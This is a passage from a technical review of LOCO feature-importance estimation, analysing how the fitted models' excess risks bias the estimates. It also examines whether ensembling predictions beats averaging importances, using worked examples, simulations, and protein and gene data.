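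A simulation by Fisher and colleagues shows the same problem for ranges. They used linear models to estimate the importance of two features while making the true relationship increasingly curved. Intervals based on model class reliance were two to four times as wide as ordinary bootstrap intervals, and they kept their coverage under moderate curvature, when the ordinary intervals began to lose theirs. Under stronger curvature, both kinds lost coverage. Larger samples generally made this worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

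Model class reliance describes how models disagree on importance, while RID and refitting average over that disagreement. None of them makes the models more accurate. Paillard and colleagues argue that averaging importances can reduce the variance of an estimate but does not reduce the individual models' excess risks. In February 2026 they formally compared this approach with averaging the models' predictions before computing importance.

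## February 2026: the error as a difference of two excess risks

In February 2026, Paillard and colleagues published an analysis of LOCO that keeps the excess risks of the fitted models in the formula for the error. Earlier theory had assumed that these excess risks become negligible, which requires the models to approach the oracle faster than n^(−1/4). They argue that large neural networks and random forests are unlikely to do so. For such networks with d features, they put the rate below n^(−1/(d + 2)), which is n^(−1/22) for 20 features. A simpler structure hidden in the data could speed up convergence, but they doubt that it would be enough to reach the required rate.

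### Two weaker assumptions

The first assumption is loss consistency. The root mean square, across cases, of the fitted model's loss minus the oracle's loss must approach zero as the sample size grows, but no particular rate is required.

The second is that the oracle's loss has a finite variance. With squared loss and noise independent of the features, this means the squared noise has a finite variance. The condition holds for normal noise but may fail for noise with very frequent extreme values.

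These assumptions replace the n^(−1/4) condition, as well as the limit on model complexity that Williamson and colleagues needed when they did not use cross-fitting. Unlike those conditions, they do not justify a confidence interval for population importance, because the excess risks in the formula are unknown.

### Deriving the LOCO error

The proof starts from the three-part split that Williamson and colleagues used. For a model f tested on n new cases,

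Rₙ(f) − R(f*) = [Rₙ(f*) − R(f*)] + [R(f) − R(f*)] + remainder

1. The first bracket is the oracle's test-set error. The oracle does not depend on the training data, so this is an average of n independent terms with mean zero and finite variance. By the central limit theorem, its typical size is proportional to n^(−1/2).
2. The second bracket is the excess risk of f, which stays as it is.
3. The remainder is the average difference between the two models' losses on the test cases, minus the expected difference. Because the test cases are new, its mean is zero, and its variance is at most the mean square of the loss difference divided by n. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a variable falls far from its mean, then bounds the remainder. Paillard and colleagues take this step from a lemma in Kennedy's review *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (2022).
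4. Under loss consistency, the mean square in step 3 approaches zero, so the remainder shrinks faster than n^(−1/2).
5. The estimated risk of f therefore differs from the oracle risk by the excess risk plus a term of order n^(−1/2). The same holds for the reduced model and its own oracle.

Subtracting the full model's result from the reduced model's gives the theorem:

LOCO estimate − population importance = (excess risk of the reduced model) − (excess risk of the full model) + a term of order n^(−1/2)

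At the start of the proof in the paper's appendix, the minus sign before the excess risk is a misprint. The appendix's conclusion has the correct sign.

The formula holds under even weaker assumptions than Paillard and colleagues make. If the loss difference does not approach zero but its mean square stays bounded, the remainder is still of order n^(−1/2) and fits within the theorem's last term. The formula therefore also covers a linear model fitted to a curved relationship, although such a model violates loss consistency.

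Paillard and colleagues titled the theorem "Excess risk dominates importance estimation with LOCO", but the formula implies this only if the difference between the two excess risks shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/2). Whether it does depends on the learning algorithm, the data, and how far the two excess risks cancel. The paper also uses n for the size of both the training and the test set, assuming the two are comparable. More training data usually reduces the excess risks, while more test data reduces only the last term.

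### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

Paillard and colleagues break down excess risk by source, using a split from Bottou and Bousquet's *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. The split compares the oracle with three models: the best model of the chosen type, the model of that type with the lowest training loss, and the model the algorithm returns.

Suppose that r is 0 in the running example and that an analyst considers only models that give both features the same weight:

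| Model | Excess risk | Increase over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, 2X₁ + X₂ | 0 | |
| Best equal-weight model, 1.5X₁ + 1.5X₂ | 0.50 | 0.50 (approximation error) |
| Lowest training loss, 1.6X₁ + 1.6X₂ | 0.52 | 0.02 (estimation error) |
| Returned by the algorithm, 1.3X₁ + 1.3X₂ | 0.58 | 0.06 (optimisation error) |

Approximation error comes from the type of model. Every fit shares it, so it causes no instability. Estimation error comes from the finite training sample and accounts for the instability seen when the training data change. Optimisation error comes from the fitting procedure. Paillard and colleagues use the term for differences between models trained on the same data with different random seeds, and link it to the Rashomon effect.

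Bottou and Bousquet, by contrast, wanted to know how precisely an algorithm should minimise the training loss when computing time is limited. They found that algorithms that minimise it poorly can still predict best, because they can process more data in the same time. They also assumed that only one model has the lowest training loss. When a network has more parameters than training cases, many models can often share the lowest loss, so the boundary between estimation and optimisation error is unclear. Optimisation error can also be negative. If the algorithm in the table had stopped at 1.5X₁ + 1.5X₂, it would have predicted better despite not reaching the lowest training loss. Paillard and colleagues stop training their networks early in this way, once further training brings no improvement.

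The link to the Rashomon effect is limited because LOCO depends on the full model only through its risk. For a given reduced model, equally accurate full models therefore give the same LOCO importance, however differently they use the features. For example, when r is 0.9, the models 2.7X₁ + 0.3X₂ and 1.3X₁ + 1.7X₂ give very different permutation importances but have the same risk, 1.098. Compared with the oracle that lacks X₁, whose risk is 1.76, both give X₁ a LOCO importance of 0.66. Different seeds change the LOCO importance only if they change the risk of the full or the reduced model.

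### An error budget at r = 0.9

The true LOCO importance of X₁ is 0.76 when r is 0.9. Suppose that the full model has an excess risk of 0.30 and the reduced model 0.20. The expected estimate is then

0.76 + 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.66

To compare this shift of −0.10 with the test-set error, suppose first that the analyst has both oracle predictors. They differ by 2(X₁ − 0.9X₂), which has variance 0.76. Writing h for this gap, the difference between their losses on one case is h² + 2h × noise, and its variance is

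2 × 0.76² + 4 × 0.76 ≈ 4.2

The standard error is therefore √(4.2/500), or about 0.09, with 500 test points, and about 0.03 with 5,000. The shift of 0.10 is about as large as the first standard error and more than three times the second.

A 95% interval that ignores the shift would contain 0.76 about 81% of the time with 500 test points, but only about 7% of the time with 5,000. The larger test set gives a more precise estimate of 0.66, which is the value for these two fitted models, not the population value of 0.76.

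The test-set errors of fitted models usually differ somewhat. If both models' prediction errors are normally distributed and unrelated to each other and to h, the standard errors become about 0.12 and 0.04.

So far the excess risks have been fixed numbers, but each depends on the training sample and the random seed. Over repeated training, the average of their difference is a bias in the importance estimate, and its spread adds variance. Paillard and colleagues mostly describe the excess risk as a source of bias, but it contributes to both. Since the test-set error averages zero for any pair of fitted models, the expected squared error is

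(average difference in excess risk)² + variance of that difference + test-set variance

Suppose that the difference averages −0.10 and has a standard deviation of 0.05 over repeated training. With the oracles' test-set variance, the budget is:

| Test points | Squared bias | Variance from training | Test-set variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.0084 | 0.14 |
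| 5,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.0008 | 0.12 |
| 50,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | 0.11 |

Using a hundred times as much test data reduces the typical error by less than a quarter. An analyst with real data cannot fill in such a table, because the bias depends on the unknown oracle risks. Retraining on new samples shows the variance from training but not the bias.

De Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024), in *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, measured how much LOCO estimates vary in practice. They split each of four real datasets into random halves, computed the importances on each half, and measured the angle between the two resulting vectors. An angle of zero means that the halves agree on the features' relative importance. Over five trials, the average angle was about 14 degrees for car fuel economy data and 64 degrees for cancer data.

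Both halves come from the same population, so all of this disagreement is estimation error. The experiment does not show how much of it came from training and how much from testing.

### Null features and negative importances

For a null feature, the two oracles are identical, so their test-set errors cancel and the importance estimate comes entirely from the excess risks and remainders of the fitted models.

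Suppose a useless feature X₃ is independent of everything else and has variance 1. The reduced model has an excess risk of 0.20. The full model makes the same predictions except for an added term, 0.32X₃, that it fitted to noise in the training data. This term raises the full model's excess risk by 0.32², or about 0.10, to 0.30, so the expected importance of X₃ is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. With 500 test points the standard error is about 0.03, so the estimate will almost always be negative.

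If a null feature and the noise both have variance 1, least squares typically gives the feature a coefficient of about 1/√N in size by chance, where N is the number of training cases. The feature's importance then averages about −1/N, or −0.01 for 100 training cases. The effect can be much larger for more flexible algorithms.

The theorem also explains why an irrelevant feature received an average importance of −0.77 in the mlr-org documentation. The full network had an excess risk of about 1.39, and the networks trained without the feature had an average excess risk of about 0.62. The estimate consists entirely of this difference (0.62 − 1.39 = −0.77).

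Population LOCO importance cannot be negative, so an estimate of −0.77 implies that the full model's excess risk is at least 0.77 higher than the reduced model's, apart from test-set error. A clearly negative estimate therefore indicates that the full model is poor and that the analyst can predict better without the feature.

Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. If the reduced model for a null feature has an excess risk of 0.30 and the full model has 0.20, the expected importance is +0.10, which looks like a small real importance. Replacing negative estimates with zero does not correct these errors, and it introduces an upward bias. If a null feature scores −0.10 and +0.10 equally often, its average score is zero before the replacement and 0.05 after it.

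Whether a feature counts as null can also depend on which models the analyst allows. *Null importance* (2026) defines a risk-based null feature as one that can be removed without changing the lowest risk achievable within a chosen class of models. If Y = X₁² + noise, X₁ is null for linear models, because no straight line in X₁ predicts better than a constant. But its population importance is 2 when the other features are independent of it. In the theorem's terms, the best linear full model has an approximation error of 2 and the reduced model has none, so the error in the importance is 0 − 2 = −2, which reduces the importance to zero.

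### When better models give worse importances

Excess risk that both models share cancels. If r is 0, the full model is 1.8X₁ + 1.1X₂, and the reduced model is 1.1X₂, then the error in the coefficient of X₂ adds 0.01 to both excess risks and has no effect on the estimated importance of X₁. Only the error in the coefficient of X₁, which adds 0.04 to the full model's excess risk, changes the estimate. Similarly, if both models miss a curved effect of an unrelated feature, their excess risks increase by the same amount.

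Cancellation is less reliable when features are correlated, because the two models must then learn different functions. At r = 0.9, the coefficient of X₂ is 1 in the full oracle and 2.8 in the oracle without X₁.

Shared error also reduces the variance that training adds to the difference. Suppose that the excess risks of the full and reduced models have standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.04 over repeated training. If they vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.064. If their correlation is 0.75, perhaps because both models trained on the same rows, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.033.

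*xplainfi* (2026), which presents an R package for feature importance, recommends several refits to get stable LOCO estimates when the algorithm uses random seeds. If the difference in excess risk has a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds, averaging over ten independent pairs of models reduces that standard deviation to 0.016. Averaging doesn't change the mean difference, so in the example at r = 0.9 the estimates would still center on 0.66 but vary less.

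Because only the difference matters, a more accurate full model does not guarantee a more accurate importance. For X₁ at r = 0.9:

| Excess risk of the full model | Excess risk of the reduced model | Expected importance (true value 0.76) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

An analyst who starts from the first row and improves only the full model moves to the third row, where the error is larger. In the second row, two equally poor models give the right answer, but an analyst cannot count on the models being equally poor. Making both excess risks small is safer, because the bias cannot exceed the larger of the two.

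An analyst who chooses an algorithm's settings for the full model and reuses them for the restricted models saves computation, but can easily improve only the full model. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen reused settings this way in their simulations and warn that the settings may not suit the restricted models. The clearest sign of a problem was in another measure, the reduction in risk from using one feature alone instead of a constant. In one design, the features affected the outcome only through interactions, so the true value was zero for every feature. With boosted trees, the absolute values of the estimates summed to between 1.7 and 6.5 times the outcome's variance, depending on the software. With two large pretrained models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, they summed to 0.07 and 0.32 times the variance. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen say the reused settings may explain part of this gap, since trees tuned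 for all the features can overfit badly when given only one. The mismatch should be smaller for LOCO, whose restricted models lack only one feature.

In the LOCO results, more accurate models usually estimated importance better. In the same interaction design, the pretrained models had average excess risks of 0.22 and 0.27 times the outcome's variance, compared with 0.40 to 0.55 for boosted trees. The pretrained models' relative LOCO importances (absolute importances scaled to add up to one) were also closer to the truth, with typical errors of 0.027 and 0.028, compared with 0.044 to 0.058 for boosted trees.

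But the more accurate models sometimes identified fewer of the relevant features. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen also checked how many of the relevant features each method ranked in its top k, where k is the true number of relevant features. With 1,000 observations, 50 features and correlations of 0.9 within pairs, TabPFN-3 found about 67% and TabICLv2 about 57%, while boosted trees averaged 75%.

### A similar split for feature effect curves

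*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026), published a month after Paillard and colleagues' paper, gives a similar analysis of curves that show how a model's predictions change with a feature. Each point on a partial dependence curve is the model's average prediction when the feature is set to the same value in every case. An accumulated local effects (ALE) curve is computed by dividing the feature's range into small intervals, averaging the change in prediction across each interval for the cases that fall in it, and adding up these averages.

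For both curves, Heiß and colleagues split the expected squared error into bias, variance from training the model, and variance from estimating the curve on finite data. They further split the bias into a part from the model and a part from the estimation. As with LOCO, more evaluation data does not remove the parts that come from the model.

Their simulations illustrate how large those parts can be. In one, the outcome depended on X₁ and X₂ through a curve and an interaction, and the two features had a correlation of 0.9. With 1,250 observations, 80% of them for training, well-tuned boosted trees gave a partial dependence curve for X₁ with a mean squared error of 0.30, of which 0.29 was squared bias. With 10,000 observations the error was still 0.18, and again nearly all of it was bias. These biases may partly reflect extrapolation, since partial dependence, like permutation importance,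 uses unrealistic combinations of features.

In another simulation, with independent features and trees that Heiß and colleagues deliberately set to overfit, the variance of one partial dependence curve was 0.112, of which 0.015 came from the finite evaluation data and the rest from training. These results cover two types of model and a handful of features, and they concern curves rather than importance scores, so they support the general point about model error more than any particular size of error in LOCO.

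The bias of a partial dependence curve is the model's average signed error, so overestimates for some cases can offset underestimates for others. LOCO's error is a difference of two excess risks. Under squared loss, each excess risk is an average of squared errors, which cannot offset each other within one model, so errors can cancel only between the full and the reduced model.

The estimation error also differs, because effect curves do not use the outcome. In the budget at r = 0.9, about 72% of the test-set variance came from noise in the outcome, which does not affect a partial dependence curve. If the feature does not interact with others in the model and the analyst centres the curve at zero, the curve's estimation variance is zero. For the model 1.8X₁ + 1.1X₂, the centred curve for X₁ has a slope of 1.8 for any set of evaluation cases, so its entire error is the gap between 1.8 and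 the true slope of 2.

Heiß and colleagues found that computing the curves on the training data added no noticeable bias and often gave a lower error than using a small validation set. This finding does not apply to LOCO, which compares losses and therefore needs separate test data.

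## February 2026: one ensemble's importance against an average of many

An analyst who does not want to depend on a single training run can train several models and combine them. With ten members, that means ten full models and, for each feature, ten reduced models. There are two ways to get a single LOCO importance from them:

- For the importance of the ensemble, the analyst averages the predictions of the ten full models, does the same for the ten reduced models, and subtracts the first ensemble's risk from the second's.
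- For the average of the members' importances, the analyst pairs each full model with a reduced model, subtracts the risks within each pair, and averages the ten differences.

Both strategies use the same fitted models, so training takes the same amount of compute. With 20 features and ten members, each strategy needs 210 models. Donnelly and colleagues averaged importances across models in their Rashomon Importance Distribution. Paillard and colleagues argue that averaging the predictions first is usually better.

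### Averaging predictions lowers both risks

Their argument starts from Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, the value at an average of inputs is at most the average of the values at those inputs. Squared loss and cross-entropy, a common loss for predicted probabilities, are both convex, so the ensemble's loss on any case is at most the average loss of its members. The same is true of its risk and excess risk.

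For squared loss, the size of the gap is known exactly. Krogh and Vedelsby derived it in 1994, and Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, build on their result:

loss of the ensemble = average loss of the members − spread of the members

The spread is the mean squared distance between the members' predictions and the ensemble's prediction. Applying this identity to the full and the reduced models and subtracting gives

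importance of the ensemble = average of the members' importances + spread of the full models − spread of the reduced models

This holds exactly on any test set if both strategies use the same test cases. The spreads do not depend on the outcome, so an analyst can compute them from the predictions alone.

Take the running example, Y = 2X₁ + X₂ + noise, with r = 0 and two members:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average over members | Ensemble |
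|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.8X₁ + 1.1X₂ | 2.1X₁ + 1.1X₂ | | 1.95X₁ + 1.1X₂ |
| Excess risk of the full model | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.035 | 0.0125 |
| Reduced model | 1.1X₂ | 0.9X₂ | | X₂ |
| Excess risk of the reduced model | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Importance of X₁ (true value 4) | 3.96 | 3.99 | 3.975 | 3.9875 |

The full models have a spread of 0.0225 and the reduced models a spread of 0.01, so the ensemble's importance exceeds the average by the difference, 0.0125. Here the ensemble is closer to the truth, but Jensen's inequality guarantees only that both risks fall, and the error in LOCO depends on the difference between them.

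Ensembling may not even lower the risk when the measure is classification accuracy, which is not convex. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" and three models give it probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Two of the three are right, but their average is 0.43, so the ensemble is wrong. In *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, Mattei and Garreau (2023) prove that adding interchangeable members never raises the expected loss if the loss is convex. For classification error they prove, under further conditions, that additional members eventually help on cases that a very large ensemble would get right and hurt on the others. When they used neural networks to tell melanomas from benign lesions, cross-entropy fell steadily as the ensemble grew, but accuracy showed no clear trend. The case for ensembling is therefore weaker when an analyst measures LOCO importance by accuracy.

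Averaging importances does not lower the members' excess risks. It also removes only part of the random variation, because members tested on the same cases share the test-set error that even the oracle predictors would have. Paillard and colleagues therefore expect the ensemble to do better when excess risk shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/2). If it shrinks faster, they acknowledge that the theory does not settle which strategy is better.

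### How much of the error an ensemble removes

Proposition 4.7 of their paper quantifies the advantage for LOCO with squared loss. It applies to B members trained in the same way, where any two members' predictions have correlation ρ. An ensemble has the same bias as its members, so its average excess risk differs from theirs only through the variance of the predictions.

Let v be the variance of one member's prediction. The sum of B predictions has variance Bv + B(B − 1)ρv, because each member contributes its own variance and each ordered pair of members contributes a covariance of ρv. Dividing by B² gives the variance of the average, which is cv, where

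c = ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

Paillard and colleagues take this variance formula from a textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning* by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009). They conclude that

error of the ensemble's importance = c × (error of the average importance) + a term of order n^(−1/2)

With ten members and a correlation of 0.3, c is 0.3 + 0.7/10 = 0.37, so the ensemble would remove 63% of the error that comes from excess risk. The factor for other cases is:

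| Correlation ρ | 2 members | 10 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The proof in the paper's appendix ends with a misprinted factor, 1 + (1 − ρ)/B. This would equal 1.07 in the example, so ensembling would increase the error.

The correlation ρ describes how two members' predictions for the same input vary together when the whole study is repeated with new training data. It equals the share of the members' prediction variance that comes from the draw of the original data. The rest comes from resampling and from random choices during fitting, and only this part disappears as the ensemble grows. Hastie and colleagues warn against confusing ρ with the correlation between the fitted models' predictions across a data set, where good models correlate because they all track the outcome. For trees trained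 on bootstrap samples, they give a ρ of 0.05 or lower as typical.

Paillard and colleagues conclude that ensembling helps more as the members become more diverse. However, c is relative to the members' error, and making the members more diverse may raise that error. Ten members with a variance of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.3 give an ensemble with a variance of 0.185. If a change in training lowers the correlation to 0.1 but raises each member's variance to 1.2, the ensemble's variance rises to 0.228, even though c falls from 0.37 to 0.19. Wood and colleagues therefore advise against maximising diversity for its own sake.

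Comparing a bagged ensemble with one of its members can also overstate the gain from ensembling, because resampling makes each member less accurate. The simplest case is a model that predicts the mean outcome of its training data. Hastie and colleagues show that the means of two bootstrap samples have a correlation of about 0.5, so a large ensemble has about half the variance of one member. But a bootstrap mean has about twice the variance of the ordinary mean, so the ensemble is only about as accurate as one model trained on all the data. Bagging deep trees does improve on a single tree trained on all the data, because resampling raises each tree's variance only slightly and the correlation between trees is low.

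### The proposition needs equal biases

The proof has a gap. Write b² and v for the squared bias and variance of the full models, and b′² and v′ for those of the reduced models. If the correlation ρ is the same for both, the expected errors of the two strategies, averaged over repeated training, are

average importance: (b′² + v′) − (b² + v)

ensemble's importance: (b′² + cv′) − (b² + cv)

It follows that

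error of the ensemble's importance = c × (error of the average importance) + (1 − c) × (b′² − b²)

The proposition omits the last term. Paillard and colleagues argue that the bias terms cancel because an ensemble has the same bias as its members. It does, but the result also requires the squared biases of the full and reduced models to be equal. The omitted term can be larger than n^(−1/2) when models approach the oracle slowly, which is the case the theory was meant to cover.

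Three cases with c = 0.37 show how much this matters:

| Squared bias, full and reduced | Variance, full and reduced | Error of the average importance | Error of the ensemble's importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.50 and 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.074 |
| 0.15 and 0.05 | 0.20 and 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.15 and 0.05 | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0 | −0.063 |

In the first row, the squared biases are equal, so the proposition holds. In the second, the error comes entirely from bias, and ensembling doesn't change it. In the third, ensembling makes the importance estimate less accurate. The full and reduced members both have an excess risk of 0.25, so their errors cancel. Ensembling lowers the excess risk to 0.187 for the full model and 0.124 for the reduced model, so both predict better, but their errors no longer cancel.

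More generally, ensembling reduces the difference in variance and leaves the difference in squared bias unchanged. If the two differences have the same sign, ensembling always brings the expected importance closer to the truth. If they have opposite signs, they partly cancel in the average importance, and ensembling can leave more of the bias difference uncancelled. In that case, with c = 0.37, ensembling increases the error whenever the difference in squared bias is more than about 69% as large as the difference in variance.

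The correlation can also differ between the full and the reduced models. Suppose the squared biases are equal and every member has a variance of 0.3, but ρ is 0.3 for the full models and 0.6 for the reduced ones. Ensembling ten members then multiplies the variance by 0.37 for the full models and 0.64 for the reduced ones. The average importance has no expected error, while the ensemble's importance is too high by 0.3 × (0.64 − 0.37), or 0.081.

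Equal biases are most plausible for a null feature, because the full and reduced models then learn the same oracle. For an important feature, the full model must also learn that feature's effect, and its estimate may be biased. For example, if the features are uncorrelated, a penalty that shrinks the coefficient of X₁ adds squared bias only to the full model, regardless of ensemble size.

In a random forest, removing a feature can also change how well the forest learns the others. Hastie and colleagues discuss forests in which each split chooses among a small random set of features, about the square root of the total. With 2 relevant features and 100 irrelevant ones, this set contains a relevant feature only 19% of the time. When LOCO leaves out one of the relevant features, the chance falls to about 10%. The reduced forest has one effect to learn instead of two, but fewer of its splits can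 use a relevant feature, so there is no reason to expect the full and reduced forests to have equal bias.

In simulations, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025, *When do Random Forests work?*) found that irrelevant features increased the squared bias of both bagged trees and random forests, while correlation among the features reduced it. LOCO removes a feature, so either effect could make the bias differ between the models with and without it. Choosing splits from random sets of features almost always reduced variance but increased squared bias, so making trees more diverse this way added bias that c does not measure.

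Revelas and colleagues also point out that some researchers calculate bias and variance by averaging over training sets first and then over inputs, while others do the reverse. The total error is the same, but an improvement may count as a reduction in bias under one method and in variance under the other. The argument above requires averaging over training sets first, because an ensemble and its members have the same average prediction at each input.

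### Results on simulated data

The proposition does not guarantee an advantage, so the experiments carry much of the weight. Paillard and colleagues used three standard test functions, each with 20 features and with noise as large as the signal. The first, Friedman 1, is

Y = 10 sin(πX₀X₁) + 20(X₂ − 0.5)² + 10X₃ + 5X₄ + noise

The first function's features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and 15 of them are irrelevant. The second, the G-function, multiplies one term per feature, so the features interact strongly. The third, the Ishigami function, combines sine waves with a fourth power and uses three features. The features in the last two functions have a correlation of 0.3.

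The models were decision trees without a depth limit and neural networks with three hidden layers and over 3,500 parameters. The researchers trained ensembles either by bagging or by seed averaging, and repeated the experiments with 100 random seeds. With plenty of noise-free data, both kinds of model could learn all three functions almost perfectly, so the experiments provide little evidence about models that cannot represent the true function. Ensembling would not remove the errors caused by that limitation.

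For LOCO, the importance of the ensemble had a lower mean squared error than the average importance, for both kinds of model and for both relevant and null features. It also generally had a higher AUC, especially in small samples. The AUC here is the chance that a random relevant feature gets a higher importance than a random null feature. With neural networks trained on 512 observations, the bagged ensemble had a lower mean squared error and a higher AUC for all three functions.

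The advantage was larger with bagging than with seed averaging. Part of this difference may come from the handicap of bootstrap members described above, which seed averaging avoids by training every member on the full training set. With seed averaging, the advantage was larger for networks than for forests. Paillard and colleagues attribute this to the networks' sensitivity to their starting weights.

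For forests, the average importance is a weak baseline because it comes from single trees grown until almost every leaf holds one training case, so each prediction includes that case's noise. In Friedman 1, the noise has a variance of about 24, nearly three times the largest importance, though much of it cancels between the full and the reduced tree. An analyst who has grown a forest would also rarely compute LOCO from its single trees, so the results for neural networks are more relevant to the choice analysts face.

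Paillard and colleagues also split the squared error of the networks' importances on Friedman 1 into squared bias and variance. Averaging importances sometimes gave lower variance than the ensemble, but it left a large bias, and the ensemble had the lower total error. Ensembling does not change the bias of the predictions, but it can reduce the bias of the importance because it reduces prediction variance. That variance raises a model's excess risk in every repetition of the study, so it contributes to the bias of the importance.

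### How true the "true" importances are

To measure these errors, Paillard and colleagues compared each importance with an estimate from n = 100,000, which they treated as the true value. For Friedman 1, one can calculate the exact values. Because the features are independent, a feature's population importance is the variance it causes in the signal when the others are fixed, averaged over their values. A uniform feature between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so X₃ has an importance of 10²/12, or 8.33, and X₄ has an importance of 5²/12, or 2.08. The square in the third term has variance 1/180, so X₂ has an importance of 20²/180, or 2.22. The first term needs numerical integration.

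| Feature | Exact LOCO importance |
|---|---|
| X₀ | 6.49 |
| X₁ | 6.49 |
| X₂ | 2.22 |
| X₃ | 8.33 |
| X₄ | 2.08 |
| Each of the other 15 | 0 |

These values provide a check on the reference estimates. Even with the oracle predictors, the standard error for X₄ would be about 0.045 with 100,000 test cases, so test-set error in the reference values should be small. Excess risk is a greater concern, because any error that persists at n = 100,000 would be counted as part of the true importance. With 512 test cases, the standard error would be about 0.6, so no strategy could reliably rank X₂ above X₄, since their importances differ by only 0.14.

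The estimates also determined which features counted as relevant, namely those with a positive importance at n = 100,000. A null feature's estimate can easily fall slightly above zero. In Friedman 1, the relevant features are clear from the formula. In the G-function, all 20 features have some effect, but most of their terms have a variance of only about 0.00003. Whether such a feature counts as relevant makes little practical difference, but it affects the AUC.

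Another simulation used 100 features, 25 of which mattered, and networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. Bagged ensembles of ten networks again gave more accurate importances and better feature selection at every sample size. The reference values are probably less accurate than those in the main experiments, because they came from only 10,000 observations for five times as many features.

Paillard and colleagues repeated the 512-observation comparison with TabICL, a pretrained model for tabular data that uses the training rows as context instead of updating its weights. Ensembles of ten gave much lower errors in the importances. Both strategies separated relevant from null features almost perfectly, so more accurate importances did not noticeably improve feature selection.

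The last simulation measured how stable the rankings were across cross-validation folds, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Besides having lower errors, ensembles gave more stable rankings for all three functions, with both networks and forests.

### Proteins and body mass index

The largest application used data from 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a British health study, to find blood proteins associated with body mass index (BMI). BMI is a crude measure of obesity because it does not distinguish fat from muscle, and proteins may describe a person's metabolism in more detail.

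Paillard and colleagues kept the 50 proteins, out of 2,922, that had the strongest individual linear associations with BMI. They then trained ten models with LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, each on its own bootstrap sample and with different settings. The ensemble had an R² of 0.62, while its members averaged 0.54.

Both strategies gave high importance to several proteins with known links to obesity, including leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite. They differed on two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2. The ensemble identified both as important, but in the average over members, their error bars (one standard deviation across five folds) largely overlapped zero.

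Nobody knows the population importance of any of these proteins, so the study's estimates can't be checked against true values. Earlier research links both proteins to insulin and body fat, which makes the ensemble's result plausible. But a protein's known biological role doesn't show how much it adds to a model that already includes the other proteins. The selection step also affects the estimates, because a protein that shares information with proteins outside the 50 can look more important than it would in a model with all 2,922.

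The gap in R² (0.62 − 0.54) implies, by Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, that the full models' spread is about 8% of the variance of BMI. The two strategies' importances for a protein differ by this spread minus the spread of the models without the protein. Those models still have the other 49 proteins, so their spread is probably similar and most of the 8% should cancel.

The members' settings may also have made the average importance look worse. Their learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 1 and their maximum depths from 5 to 30, so some members were probably poorly tuned. An ensemble can dilute a bad member's errors, while an average of importances gives that member's importance the same weight as the others. The study did not compare the ensemble with one well-tuned model trained on all the data.

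### Known genes among shuffled ones

A test on breast cancer data has a partial ground truth. The data cover the activity of 50 genes in 572 patients, and the task is to predict which of four cancer subtypes a patient has. Earlier research had linked ten of the genes to breast cancer. Paillard and colleagues shuffled the values of each of the other 40 among the patients, which removes any real connection with the subtype.

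The shuffling follows *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (Janssen, Guan and Robeva, 2022). Two earlier studies had used the same 50 genes and assumed that the 40 chosen at random from over 17,000 were unrelated to breast cancer. Shuffling makes that assumption much safer.

The researchers trained ensembles of ten neural networks and ensembles of ten logistic regressions with a penalty on large coefficients. They measured LOCO importance by cross-entropy, so Jensen's inequality applies but Proposition 4.7, which assumes squared loss, does not. They repeated tenfold cross-validation with ten random seeds. For both kinds of model, the ensemble's importance scores ranked more of the ten known genes near the top and separated them better from the shuffled genes.

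The 40 shuffled genes are true null features, so a high rank for one of them is certainly a mistake. A low rank for one of the ten known genes is not necessarily a mistake, because a gene linked to breast cancer can have a LOCO importance near zero if the other nine provide the same information. The test can therefore show whether a method separates known genes from noise, but not whether the importances have the right size. Shuffling also removes the correlations between the 40 genes and the rest, which makes the task easier than it would be with real irrelevant genes.

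The result for logistic regression needs the same caution as bagging in general. The ensemble's logistic regressions can differ only if they train on different samples, and a single one trained on all the available patients might have done about as well.

### Why forests underestimate importance

A random forest is already an ensemble, often of hundreds of trees, but its LOCO importances can still be badly biased. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated an outcome equal to 5W minus twice the sum of 20 other features, plus noise. The features and the noise all had variance 1, and every pair of features had the same correlation. The true normalised LOCO importance of W is 25, the square of its coefficient, whatever the correlation. Ordinary random forests underestimated it, and the error grew as the correlation increased. They found the same problem in three software packages.

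They also plotted the forest's prediction against W with the other features held at zero. The true relationship is a line with slope 5, but the forest's predictions deviated more from it as the correlation rose. Verdinelli and Wasserman attribute the low importances to overfitting. Hastie and colleagues' comparison of random forests to ridge regression suggests a different explanation. Ridge regression is a linear method that shrinks all coefficients towards zero and the coefficients of correlated features towards each other. Because a forest chooses the candidate features for each split at random, each relevant feature is used at some of the important splits, and averaging the trees then reduces the contribution of any one feature. In this simulation W has a coefficient of 5 and the features correlated with it have coefficients of −2, so shrinking them towards each other would reduce the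 estimated effect of W.

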